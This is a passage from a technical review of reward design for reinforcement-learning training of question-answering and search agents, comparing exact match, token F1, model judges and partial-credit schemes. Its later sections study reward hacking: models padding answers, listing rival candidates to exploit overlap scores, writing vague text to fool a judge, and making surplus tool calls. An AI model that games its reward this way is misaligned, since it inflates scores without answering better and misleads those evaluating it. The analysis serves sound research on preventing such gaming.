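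| Benchmark | Binary (%) | Dense (%) | Difference (points) | Standard deviation, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2 | 23.3 | +8.9 | 6.4 |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6 | 19.2 | +6.4 | 1.7 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 45.4 | 40.5 | +4.9 | 1.5 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 37.0 | 37.7 | −0.7 | 3.6 |

The largest difference, on PhysReason, is the least reliable, because the binary run in this comparison scored about 11 points below the other two binary runs. Changing the seed therefore affected the score at least as much as changing the reward did. The differences on PhysOlym-A and OlympiadBench-Physics are more than three times the variation between seeds, but Yang trained the dense version only once, so how much its scores vary between seeds is unknown.

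The design also favours the binary reward because Yang removed problems that the model never solved, where partial credit could help most. Yang also removed those it always solved, and the two groups made up about 22% of the total. The dense reward gave credit for units, format and symbolic form, so its poor results can't show what a reward for closeness alone would do.

*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller result in the same direction. In preliminary runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 31% with a judge that gave partial credit for intermediate steps and 34% with a binary reward. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 5 points because the test had only 100 problems, so the difference may be chance. Training also used groups of two, for which GRPO always produces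 advantages of +1 and −1 when the rewards differ, so the amount of partial credit affects only which rollout gets the +1.

### Correct answers as evidence of correct reasoning

A binary reward checks only the final answer, so it also rewards lucky guesses. Its supporters can still argue that it improves reasoning indirectly, because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, formalize this argument as a theorem about GRPO.

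Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β and that groups are large enough for their averages to be stable. The average reward is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β,

and with σ as the standard deviation, the expected advantages are

after sound reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

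after flawed reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ.

The expected advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning, so on average GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. Suppose that a quarter of rollouts reason soundly, and that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability α = 0.8 and flawed reasoning with probability β = 0.2. The average reward is 0.35, its standard deviation σ is about 0.48, and the expected advantages are +0.94 for sound reasoning and −0.31 for flawed reasoning. Training would favour sound reasoning even though 43% of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

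Wen and colleagues checked the idea on a 32-billion-parameter model, larger than most in this literature, that was trained on mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model judged whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training onward. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption can fail, because a binary reward will strengthen a bad habit that happens to produce correct answers.

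The theorem assumes that all wrong answers earn 0, so it doesn't compare ways of scoring them. But its proof works for any reward, including a graded one, that is higher on average after sound reasoning than after flawed reasoning. The value of partial credit therefore depends on whether it widens or narrows that difference.

In the same example, suppose half of the wrong answers earn 0.8, regardless of the reasoning behind them. This partial credit adds noise, so the expected advantage of sound reasoning falls from +0.94 to +0.63. If instead all wrong answers that follow sound reasoning earn 0.8, and only those, the expected advantage rises from +0.94 to +1.19. The theorem therefore supports a binary reward only where an answer's closeness is a poor guide to the reasoning behind it.

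### Why potential-based shaping doesn't protect near misses

Reinforcement learning researchers knew long before language models that extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

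Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give such encouragement safely. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that estimates how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Moving to a better state earns a payment, and moving back costs the same amount (if γ is 1), so riding in circles earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that no other form can guarantee this for every task.

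The guarantee has a condition that matters for near misses. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the extra rewards over an attempt of N steps. Almost everything cancels, and the total is

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

The first state is the same whatever the agent does, but the final state depends on its choices. In an example from Grześ, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With the extra rewards, the ending with no reward of its own becomes the better choice for any γ above about 0.1. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 fixes this.

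Potential-based shaping rules out rewards for ending in a particular final state, and a reward for a near miss is one of these. Suppose a search agent's potential is the token F1 of its current best answer. Finding "John Adams" raises the potential from 0 to 0.80, so the agent gains 0.80. When the agent submits that answer, the potential must return to 0, and the agent loses the 0.80. With no discount, the total is the same as under a binary reward. GRPO in its usual form gives the whole rollout one advantage based on its total reward, so potential-based shaping would be safe but wouldn't help with groups in which every answer is wrong. It could help an algorithm that assigns credit to separate steps.

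A reward that lacks the general guarantee may still leave the best policy for a particular task unchanged. With token F1, if the model can work out the reference answer, giving it earns 1 and no other answer earns more, so the best policy is the same as with exact match. Training may still fail to reach that policy, since GRPO would give "John Adams" an advantage of +2 if the other four answers in the group shared no words with the reference. If the model is unsure of the answer, the best policy can change, because an answer that partly matches several possibilities may have a higher expected F1 than the model's best guess.

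## The case for changing what counts as a match

A third view is that whether the comparison captures meaning matters more than whether rewards are binary or graded. Exact match and token F1 both compare strings, so both give "Samuel Clemens" no credit when the reference answer is "Mark Twain", even though the names refer to the same person. Researchers have proposed four main fixes: asking a language model whether two answers agree, storing every valid answer, giving credit for correct facts found along the way, and allowing a margin of error for numbers.

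### Asking a model whether two answers agree

A model judge reads the question, the reference answer and the trained model's answer, and its verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Under the judge prompt in Wan and colleagues, the judge should accept paraphrases, minor typos, common abbreviations of names and different date formats. It should treat 1 km and 1000 m as equal, and allow a small numerical error unless the question requires an exact value. If the question asks for several items, the answer must contain the same set as the reference. Hedged answers ("maybe", "I think") and answers that add claims contradicting the reference count as wrong. There is no partial credit, and the judge should not try to answer the question itself.

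A judge that followed these rules would accept "J. Q. Adams" and reject "John Adams", whereas token F1 scores "John Adams" higher. It would also correct other F1 errors that Wan and colleagues list. Their F1 code gave full marks to the integers modulo 2 when the reference was the even integers, because the two are written with the same symbols, and gave 0 to "Second" when the reference was "2".

Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with token F1 as the reward and then with a judge, keeping the other settings the same and running each version three times. The judge-trained agent scored well above the other on the learning curves, but the paper gives no separate final score for this change. The original agent, trained with F1, averaged 61.4% on 1,176 test questions, and the final agent averaged 71.1%. The final agent also had a different training algorithm, better training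 questions and more forgiving handling of errors at test time, so the judge can't account for the whole 9.7-point gain.

The test also favoured the judge-trained agent. A model judge marked the test answers, and it agreed with the training judge, a cheaper model from the same company, on 97.6% of them. The judge-trained agent had therefore trained on nearly the same measure as the test, while the other agent had trained on a rough substitute. The advantage could partly come from quirks the two judges share. However, training with a cheap judge from another company worked about as well, which makes that explanation less likely.

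The binary reward worked better than the graded one in this comparison. That doesn't show whether near misses should earn credit, because Wan and colleagues didn't train an agent with exact match or with a judge that gave partial credit.

The two judges disagreed on 28 of the 1,176 answers, and Wan and colleagues checked these by hand. The cheaper judge was wrong 15 times: it rejected 11 correct answers and accepted four wrong ones. The stronger judge was wrong 13 times, always by rejecting a correct answer. Checking only disagreements can't find mistakes that both judges made, although the stronger judge agreed closely with human readers in a separate check of 100 of its verdicts. Even a rare false acceptance can do some damage, since GRPO would give that answer an advantage of +2 if the other four in its group were wrong.

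Judging costs more than comparing strings, but the cost is modest. Training for 320 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, took at most about 164,000 verdicts. For each verdict, the judge reads only a question and some short answers, and the training judge cost a fifth as much as the test judge.

A binary judge gives no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Wan and colleagues addressed this by choosing questions of suitable difficulty, which meant generating 256 rollouts per question in advance. In the harder half of their final training set, the agent's success rate on each question was between 2.5% and 10%. At those rates, a group of eight answers would still have a 43% to 82% chance of containing no correct answer.

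### Storing every valid answer

A judge can also reject a correct answer because the dataset doesn't list it. One question in MuSiQue is who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released music on labels owned by Warner Music Group and others owned by Sony Music Entertainment, but the dataset lists only Warner. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) collected such missing answers automatically.

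1. Five search agents attempted each of 49,938 questions 16 times, producing about 4 million rollouts.
2. A model judge removed answers that meant the same as the reference. If none of an agent's 16 attempts matched the reference, the researchers discarded all its answers to that question, on the assumption that it couldn't solve it. After they removed duplicates, 208,829 rollouts remained.
3. Four commercial language models checked whether the retrieved passages supported each remaining answer. The 19,529 rollouts that won at least three votes went through.
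4. One of those four models then merged different wordings of the same answer, so that "NDZ" and "Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma" became two accepted forms of one answer.

Two of the researchers checked 100 answers that had received at least three of the four votes, and agreed with 96% of them. Requiring only one vote would have lowered agreement to 64%. Requiring all four would have raised it to 99% but halved the number of rollouts. The procedure found additional answers for 19% of all questions and 27.6% of MuSiQue questions. But its second step adds no answers to a question if every agent fails to match the reference because the reference itself is wrong.

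Zhang and colleagues then scored each rollout with answer-level F1, which applies the F1 formula to whole answers instead of words:

AnsF1 = 2 × correct answers / (answers given + reference answers).

One alternative to token F1 is to compute F1 over whole answers, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted form. If the correct answers are Warner and Sony, naming one scores 2/3, naming both scores 1, and naming both plus a wrong third company scores 0.8. "John Adams" scores 0 against "John Quincy Adams", because shared words no longer get partial credit.

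The training reward was 0 for bad formatting and 0.1 for a well-formatted rollout with no correct answer. Otherwise it was

R = 1 − α(1 − AnsF1), with α = 0.4.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a second agent on the same questions with only the original reference answers. The table shows average AnsF1 on four benchmarks that require linking several facts.

| Model size | Original references | Added answers |
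|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 35.8% | 43.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 44.4% | 48.4% |

The measure partly favours the new method. These benchmarks store one reference answer per question, and an agent that gives two answers can earn 2/3 if one matches, but the comparison agent always gave one. When Zhang and colleagues pooled three rollouts from the 7-billion-parameter comparison agent, its score rose to 46.0%. AmbigQA, where human annotators listed an average of 2.1 answers per question, is a fairer test. On it, the 7-billion-parameter agents scored 48.1% with added answers and 44.6% without.

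The same 2/3 score also creates an incentive to hedge during training, and the actual reward strengthens it. When there is one reference answer, a rollout that gives two answers, one of them correct, receives a reward of 0.87. Suppose a model assigns one candidate a 50% chance of being correct and another a 20% chance. Under plain AnsF1, the expected score is 0.50 for naming only the first and 0.47 for naming both, so giving one answer is better. Under the reward with α = 0.4, the expected values are 0.55 and 0.64, so naming both is better.

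Experiments with α fit this arithmetic. At α = 0.2, any rollout with a correct answer earned at least 0.8, and the model quickly learned to list many answers. At α = 0.8, it nearly always gave one answer. With the chosen value of 0.4, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave several answers to 47% of MuSiQue test questions, although the researchers' procedure found additional valid answers for only about 20%. On the other six benchmarks with both figures, the agent gave several answers 1.7 to 2.5 times as often as the procedure found additional valid ones. The procedure probably misses some valid answers, but a gap this large suggests that many of the extra answers are hedges.

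### Credit for entities found along the way

A search agent can get most of a search right and still give a final answer that shares no words with the reference. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, reward such rollouts for the correct people, places and things they identified. Programs often create synthetic training questions by replacing names with descriptions. A program might start with "Who was the director of Titanic?" and replace the title with "the 1997 film starring Leonardo DiCaprio". It might then replace the actor's name with a description of the Oscar he won. Training normally makes no use of the replaced names, but Zhao and colleagues keep them as a checklist for scoring rollouts.

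A correct rollout earns 1. A wrong one earns

0.3 × (hidden names it found / most found by any rollout in its group),

and a rollout with a formatting error or excessive length earns 0. If one rollout on the Titanic question finds both the actor and the film, a wrong rollout that finds only the actor earns 0.15.

To test whether these names indicate progress, Zhao and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question from a 7-billion-parameter agent. The correct rollouts found more of the names on average than the wrong ones on 1,939 questions, and fewer on 487. This is good evidence that finding the names correlates with answering correctly. But the reward uses the names only to rank wrong rollouts, and the comparison doesn't test whether a wrong rollout that found more names was closer to the answer.

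One failed rollout in the paper shows both the appeal and the weakness of entity matching. The question describes the polar explorer Karl Weyprecht, and the hidden names are his ship (the Tegetthoff), the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. The agent answered Julius von Payer, who led the expedition with Weyprecht. Token F1 would give this answer 0, although the agent had found the right expedition. Entity matching would credit two of the three names, but the agent mentioned the Founder's Medal only as one of two medals that Payer might have won, so the rule would reward a guess as if it were a finding.

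Training with entity credit improved results on every set of benchmarks, but the gains were often small. The first row below is an average over seven question-answering benchmarks, and the other rows show results on harder tests of web research.

| Benchmark | Model size | Correct answers only | With entity credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven question-answering sets | 7 billion | 61.4% | 64.2% |
| GAIA | 7 billion | 33.0% | 36.9% |
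| BrowseComp | 7 billion | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| GAIA | 30 billion | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| BrowseComp | 30 billion | 12.3% | 12.9% |

The GAIA test has only 103 questions, so the gains there amount to about four questions for the smaller model and one for the larger. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

Raising the bonus weight from 0.3 to 0.5 erased most of the gain on GAIA and all of it on BrowseComp, and put the 7-billion-parameter agent below ordinary GRPO on two other benchmarks. Since GRPO cancels the weight in groups with no correct answer, the damage must come from groups that contain one. For example, a group might have one correct rollout, one wrong rollout that found both names, one that found a single name and two that found none. The wrong rollout that found both names gets an advantage of +0.03 with a weight of 0.3 and +0.40 with a weight of 0.5. At the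 higher weight, training clearly reinforces a wrong rollout even though the group contains a correct one.

Zhao and colleagues look for exact strings, and only in the agent's own reasoning. If they also searched the retrieved passages, an agent would earn credit for names it had retrieved but overlooked. In early experiments, they had a language model judge whether the reasoning mentioned each name, but the agent learned to earn credit by writing long, vaguely relevant passages that misled the judge. This trick is harder to use on a judge that compares two short answers. Results improved slightly when a language model wrote five to ten variants of each name before training and the scorer searched for those. The 30-billion-parameter agent scored 49.2% on GAIA with this method, compared with 48.5% with exact strings.

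Entity credit doesn't penalise mentioning wrong names, and one-sided rewards like this can fail badly. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use chemistry software and, in one version, rewarded it for the share of required tool calls it made. It learned to make 18 calls per question when about three were needed, and 97% of its attempts ran out of calls before giving an answer. Penalising unnecessary calls fixed the problem. Zhao and colleagues saw no such collapse, and their agent made fewer tool calls than the one trained without entity credit. Their reward gives 0 to rollouts that run too long and at most 0.3 to any wrong answer, which may explain the difference.

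When a question asks for a list, each correct entity an agent finds while searching is part of the answer. In *SPADER*, Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter agents on such questions. They rewarded the final list by its answer-level F1, and gave each search a penalty plus a bonus for any new correct entities. The bonus was larger for entities that few other rollouts in the group had found. On the QAMPARI benchmark, one of the agents reached an F1 of 0.343, compared with 0.226 for ordinary GRPO. Shi and colleagues also changed the algorithm to give each search its own advantage, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

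Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, go further and score the reasoning without comparing answers. After the model finishes reasoning, their method computes the probability that it would write the reference answer next, and rewards the reasoning with the logarithm of that probability. If the reference is 33, reasoning that gives "33" a probability of 50% gets a higher reward than reasoning that gives it 5%, even if the model then writes a different answer in both cases. On mathematics with checkable answers, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. The reward still depends on the exact wording of the reference answer, because the method uses the probability of that particular string.

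### A margin of error for numbers

Exact matching works especially poorly for measured or calculated quantities. In another experiment, Dariani and colleagues based part of the reward on whether the model's final answer repeated the exact values that the chemistry tools should have returned. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, but 92% were within 1%. If a tool returns a molecular weight of 217.06 and the model writes 217.1, an exact check rejects an answer that is off by less than 0.02%. The problem grows when a question needs several numbers. If three numbers each match independently at these rates, all three pass an exact check 19% of the time and a check with a 1% margin 78% of the time.

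Dariani and colleagues report that this reward was the least stable of those they tested, and they blame exact matching. They didn't train a model with a reward that allows a margin of error, so their figures show how many close answers an exact check rejects, but not how much a more tolerant check would improve training.

A margin of error keeps the reward binary. With a margin of 1%, an answer a matches a reference a\* if

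|a − a\*| ≤ 0.01 × |a\*|.

The right margin depends on what the number means. For a year such as 1912, a 1% margin would accept any year from 1893 to 1931. One of the chemistry questions uses the database identifier 612298, and a 1% margin would accept more than 12,000 other identifiers, which may belong to unrelated compounds. Rounding makes sense for weights and distances, but identifiers and most dates and counts need an exact match. Any fixed margin also rejects answers that fall just outside it, such as 19.8 in Yang's physics example.

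### Which failures each repair removes

The fixes address different failures of token overlap. Only entity credit is designed to rank rollouts in a group where every answer is wrong. A binary judge, answer-level F1 and a numeric margin give all the well-formatted rollouts in such a group the same reward.

| Failure of token F1 | Model judge | Answer-level F1 | Entity credit | Numeric margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
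| Correct answers lose credit for their wording | mostly removed | removed for stored forms | depends on the answer check | removed for rounded numbers |
| Wrong answers earn credit for shared words | mostly removed | removed | removed, but guessed names can earn credit | removed if the margin suits the quantity |
| Valid answers missing from the dataset score low | kept | removed where the search finds them | kept | kept |
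| Hedging between answers can pay | removed if the judge follows its rules | kept | depends on the answer check | depends on how the scorer treats lists |
| Sound work before a dissimilar wrong answer earns nothing | kept | kept | partly removed | kept |

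## How overlap rewards are gamed by padding and listing answers

A model that is unsure which of two answers is right can give both. Exact match gives the pair no credit, but most other scores give it some if it contains the reference answer. This is a form of reward hacking, because the model gets a higher reward without getting better at answering the question, and the reader still has to work out which answer is right. Padding is a cruder form, in which the model adds text that may happen to contain the right words. Both work best under cover match and under token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Token F1 also penalizes extra words, which reduces the incentive to list answers but doesn't remove it.

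### What an unsure model gains by listing

Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to k candidate answers. It considers them equally likely, exactly one is correct, and they all have the same number of words and share none. If the model lists m of them, separated by commas, the list contains the reference answer with probability m/k. When it does, the answer is m times as long as the reference, so its F1 is 2/(m + 1). The expected score is therefore

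E[F1] = (m/k) × 2/(m + 1) = 2m / (k(m + 1)).

This rises with every candidate added. A single guess earns 1/k on average, and listing all k earns 2/(k + 1).

| Answer and score | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, any of the four scores | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All candidates, exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All candidates, token F1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| All candidates, token recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
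| All candidates, cover match | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ten candidates, listing all of them instead of one multiplies the expected reward by ten under recall or cover match. Under token F1, listing more candidates never doubles the expected reward, and most of the gain comes from the first few additions. Listing two candidates instead of one raises the expected F1 by a third, and listing three raises it by half.

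Candidates are rarely equally likely. If there are only two possible answers, listing both guarantees an F1 of 2/3, while guessing the more likely one gives an expected F1 equal to its probability. Listing both therefore gives a higher expected F1 whenever the more likely answer has a probability below 2/3. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 60% to Andrew Jackson and 40% to James Monroe, naming both would raise its expected F1 from 0.60 to 0.67 but lower its expected exact-match score from 0.60 to 0.

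The same threshold applies within a GRPO group. Suppose one rollout lists two candidates, including the correct one, and the other four each give a single answer that is either fully right or shares no words with the reference. The list has a positive advantage if fewer than two thirds of the others are right. Its advantage is +2 if none are right, +0.29 if two are, and −2 if all four are. Training would therefore discourage lists on questions the model has mastered and encourage them most on questions it otherwise gets wrong, where supporters of graded rewards most want a training signal.

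### A threshold of half the F1 score

In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a more general rule for classifiers, programs that decide which labels apply to an item. To maximize F1, a classifier with accurate probabilities should apply a label when its probability is above half of the best F1 the classifier can achieve. They also proved that a classifier with no useful information should apply the label to every item. That proof uses the expression 2cb/(a + c), where a is the number of items that should have the label, c is the number that receive it and b is the share of all items that should have it. With one correct answer among k candidates and m of them listed, this becomes 2m/(k(m + 1)), the formula above.

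The threshold result should be applied to rewards with more care, because it concerns one F1 score computed over a large collection of decisions, whereas a reward scores one answer at a time. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) treats these as separate problems and proves that, under a technical condition, their solutions converge as the collection grows, but a question with two or three candidates is far from that limit.

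For a single answer, however, the same rule follows from a short calculation. Let the reference have n words and the answer c words, and let S be the number of words the model expects them to share. The expected F1 is

E = 2S / (c + n).

Adding a word that has probability p of being in the reference changes this to 2(S + p)/(c + n + 1), which is larger when

p > S / (c + n) = E/2.

So if the model knows how long the reference is, a new word is worth adding when its chance of being in the reference is more than half the answer's expected F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, a new word that is more likely than not to be in the reference is always worth adding.

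Under this rule, a model should list more answers when its best guess is less likely to be right. With one-word answers, a candidate with a 10% chance of being right is worth adding if the best guess has a 15% chance, but not if the best guess has a 60% chance. Lipton and colleagues found the same problem when they applied F1 to medical articles and a vocabulary of 26,853 subject terms. If the classifier lost the information it needed to recognise a rare term, it could maximise average F1 across terms by applying that term to many articles, a behaviour they call "far from desirable".

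Joining listed answers with "or" lowers the score, because the word is almost never in the reference. A comma followed by a space does not, because text normalisation deletes the comma. If either name is the reference, "Jackson, Monroe" scores 2/3, while "Jackson or Monroe", which has three words, scores 1/2. Picking one of the two names at random also scores 1/2 on average, so using "or", the natural way to express doubt, removes the gain from listing one-word answers. With two-word names, a list joined by "or" still scores 4/7, or 0.57.

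### Leaving out the uncertain part

The same rule can favour shorter answers. Suppose the reference is "13 May 1912" and the model is sure of the month and year but not the day. "May 1912" earns 0.8, so adding a day raises the expected score only if the model is more than 40% sure of it. This may be a reasonable way to admit uncertainty, but exact match would give it 0. (A numeric distance reward has its own version of this hedge, in which an unsure model guesses a value in the middle.)

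In other cases the shorter answer is useless. When a question asks for a palace and the reference is "Greenwich Palace", the one-word answer "Palace" scores 0.67. The wrong guess "Hampton Court Palace" scores 0.4, so the model scores higher by repeating a word from the question than by naming the wrong building.

Copying becomes a serious problem when the model can see all of the text that the reward compares with its answer. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested a reward equal to the token F1 between a user's instruction and the model's response. They call it "trivially hackable" because a response that repeats the instruction gets full marks. They used the reward only to choose among responses from an 8-billion-parameter model, not to train one. On one benchmark, the average quality score fell from 29.99 with a single response to 24.71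 when they picked the response with the highest reward out of 16. In question answering the reference answer is hidden, so copying from the question helps only when the question and the reference share words.

### Padding and listing under token recall

Padding and listing both appeared in training runs by Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*. They removed between one and four names, dates, terms or numbers from Wikipedia paragraphs and trained search agents to fill the gaps. In one example, a paragraph about an American football player is missing his league, his team and his university. Half of the reward depended on the format and half on the answer. Wu's team compared three ways of scoring the answer, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

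- token recall;
- token recall minus a penalty for long answers;
- a verdict of 1 or 0 from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

With plain recall, the model learned to add large amounts of irrelevant text, because extra words can never lower recall. With the penalty, answers became much shorter, but the model began to list candidate answers within the length it was allowed. A judge then rated answers from these two versions and from a third trained with a judge. The judge-trained version scored 34.71 points above the plain-recall version and 19.48 points above the penalty version, so the penalty closed less than half of the gap.

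The formula for the penalty explains why listing survived. The reward for an answer was

R = recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), 0), 4).

The penalty is zero until the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, because the logarithm is zero or negative up to that point. After that, each doubling in length adds 0.2 to the penalty, and the outer limit of 4 caps it at 0.8.

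| Answer length | Penalty | Reward if it contains the reference | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as the reference | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times the reference | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 16 times | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 32 times | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 64 times | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 128 times | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

A model choosing among eight answers of equal length could list them all without a penalty. With 16 equally likely candidates, the average reward would be 0.06 for a single guess, 0.5 for a list of eight, and 0.8 for a list of all 16, despite the penalty. A thousand-word answer that contained the whole reference would still get at least 0.2, while a short answer with none of the right words would get 0. If every other rollout in its group were short and wrong, the thousand-word answer would be the only one with a positive advantage.

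The task may explain the generous limit. In the football example, the model returned the whole paragraph with the gaps filled, about 39 words, of which only eight had been missing. If the stored reference contained only the missing words, a stricter limit would have penalised a correct response. The same penalty settings make less sense for ordinary questions with short answers.

The judge-trained agent's lead of 34.71 points is probably inflated. Wu and colleagues describe the judge that rated the answers as "Qwen-72b", which appears to be the same model that supplied the training reward. If so, the agent was trained on the measure used to test it. This doesn't explain the padding, which also showed up in the length of the responses. But the experiment didn't include token F1 or exact match, so it is evidence against rewarding recall, not against rewarding F1. The paper's main comparisons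 between systems also use token recall, so differences in answer length may explain some of the differences in score.

### Why ZeroSearch chose token F1

*ZeroSearch* also uses token F1 as its reward to discourage padding. The paper reports that, in preliminary experiments, a reward it calls exact match often led the model to write "excessively long answers" to improve its chance of including the correct one.

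That explanation doesn't fit exact match as the paper defines it for testing, because a long answer that merely includes the reference would score 0. Adding text to include the right answer would raise the score under cover match, so the preliminary reward was probably a form of cover match, although the paper doesn't call it that.

If so, the observation is a good reason to prefer token F1 to cover match. With four equally likely candidates, listing them all instead of guessing one raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 1 under cover match, but only to 0.40 under F1. The observation is not a reason to prefer F1 to strict exact match, because the same list would receive no reward under exact match. The paper gives no figures for the preliminary runs, so it is unclear how long the answers became or how often this happened.

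### The same failure with tool calls

The chemistry agent described earlier, which Dariani and colleagues rewarded for making the required tool calls with the right arguments, shows that an agent may make many surplus calls when they aren't penalized. Its tool recall was 98.25%, but its tool precision was only 19.70%, counting both surplus repeats of a needed tool and calls to tools the question didn't need as errors. About half of its calls went to a tool it had already used, and it called roughly nine different tools per question.

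Dariani's team then replaced recall with F1 over the same calls, so unnecessary and repeated calls lowered the reward. Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps without first imitating correct examples.

| Result | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tool precision | 19.70% | 94.33% |
| Tool recall | 98.25% | 89.98% |
| Tool F1 | 32.82% | 92.11% |
| Calls per question (3.15 needed) | 18.33 | 3.06 |
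| Attempts that ran out of calls | 97% | 0% |

The fair comparison for the 32.82% result is 92.11%, about 59 percentage points higher, because the two rewards differ only in how they treat extra calls. The paper instead compares it with 95.38%, which comes from a different F1 reward.

With F1 as the reward, the agent made slightly fewer calls than necessary rather than hedging with extra ones, and its recall was lower than its precision. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward had a larger gap, with 93.10% precision and 77.27% recall, although it had a similar imbalance before training. This suggests that F1 doesn't always lead to listing in practice. However, a tool's description usually makes clear what it does, so an agent choosing tools may have less reason to hedge than one choosing between two people who both fit a question.

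### Whether token F1 itself leads to lists

The calculations show that token F1 rewards some lists, but clear reports of models learning to list under token F1 are hard to find. The observed cases involve related rewards. Wu and colleagues saw padding under recall and listing under recall with a length penalty, and *ZeroSearch* reports padding under what was probably cover match. In the case closest to token F1, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with F1 over whole answers, and it often gave more than one answer. But their reward gave lists more credit than plain F1 would, and the agent was supposed to give several answers when a question had more than one.

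Exact-match scores put some limits on how common listing can be, because a list of rival answers fails exact match. After training with token F1, the best 7-billion-parameter agent in *ZeroSearch* averaged 40.93% exact match on seven sets of questions, and a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 8.82% before training to 34.47%. The models must therefore have learned to give a single short answer to many questions. Their other answers could still include lists, since exact match counts a list, a wrong answer and a correct answer in different words all as failures.

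The results in Wan and colleagues suggest looking for listing on harder questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a judge accepted 92.0% of the answers from their agent trained with token F1. If the judge rejected lists of rival answers, at most 8% of the answers there were lists. On BrowseComp, a much harder test of web research, it accepted only 1.87%, so almost any share of the answers could have been lists. An unsure model also has the most to gain from listing on this kind of question.

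Listing may also be rare under token F1 because models seldom try it, and GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in a rollout. The usual prompts encourage short answers. *ZeroSearch* instructs the model to answer "without detailed illustrations" and gives "Beijing" as an example. If a model does list two candidates, it may well write "or" between them and lose some or all of the benefit. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues used almost the same instruction and their agent still learned to pad its answers. Its incentive to pad was much larger, since recall doesn't penalise extra words.

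A researcher could test for listing by counting the answers that name more than one candidate, especially on questions the model rarely answers correctly. If token F1 rises during training while exact match falls, the model may be replacing single guesses with lists or writing correct answers in fuller sentences. Reading a sample of answers would show which is happening.

### Limiting the length

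A length limit is easy to add, but it has to be strict to prevent listing. The penalty in Wu and colleagues starts when an answer reaches eight times the length of the reference. Even if it started as soon as the answer was longer than the reference, listing two equally likely candidates would earn 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing one. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower the reward for listing to 0.5 and remove the gain.

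That stricter penalty would also reduce the reward for correct answers. "President John Quincy Adams" has one word more than the reference and would earn 0.79. The memory agent's correct 14-word sentence about Spotify, quoted earlier, would earn −0.90 against its one-word reference, while a wrong one-word answer would earn 0. The model would therefore learn to shorten its answers before it learned to answer correctly.

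A fixed word limit prevents some padding and listing, but it affects questions unequally. A five-word limit lets a model list five surnames but only two full names, and it rules out the full titles of many books and films. Word limits work better against extreme padding than against answers that list two or three well-chosen candidates.

### Requiring a single answer

Another option is to give no reward to an answer that contains more than one candidate. This removes the incentive to list answers, but a simple program can't always recognise a list. Rejecting answers with commas would exclude "London, England", a reference answer from an example in *ZeroSearch*. Rejecting those with "and" or "or" would exclude titles such as *Pride and Prejudice*, as well as correct answers to questions that ask for several things. A model could also separate names with only spaces, and token F1 would give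 the list the same score as if it had commas.

Restricted formats are more reliable when the answer has a predictable form. A field that accepts only one number or one calendar date can't hold a second answer. For names and phrases, the scorer has to detect where one answer ends and the next begins, which usually requires a list of known names or a language model.

### Giving precision more weight

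Token F1 belongs to a family of scores that can give precision and recall different weights:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

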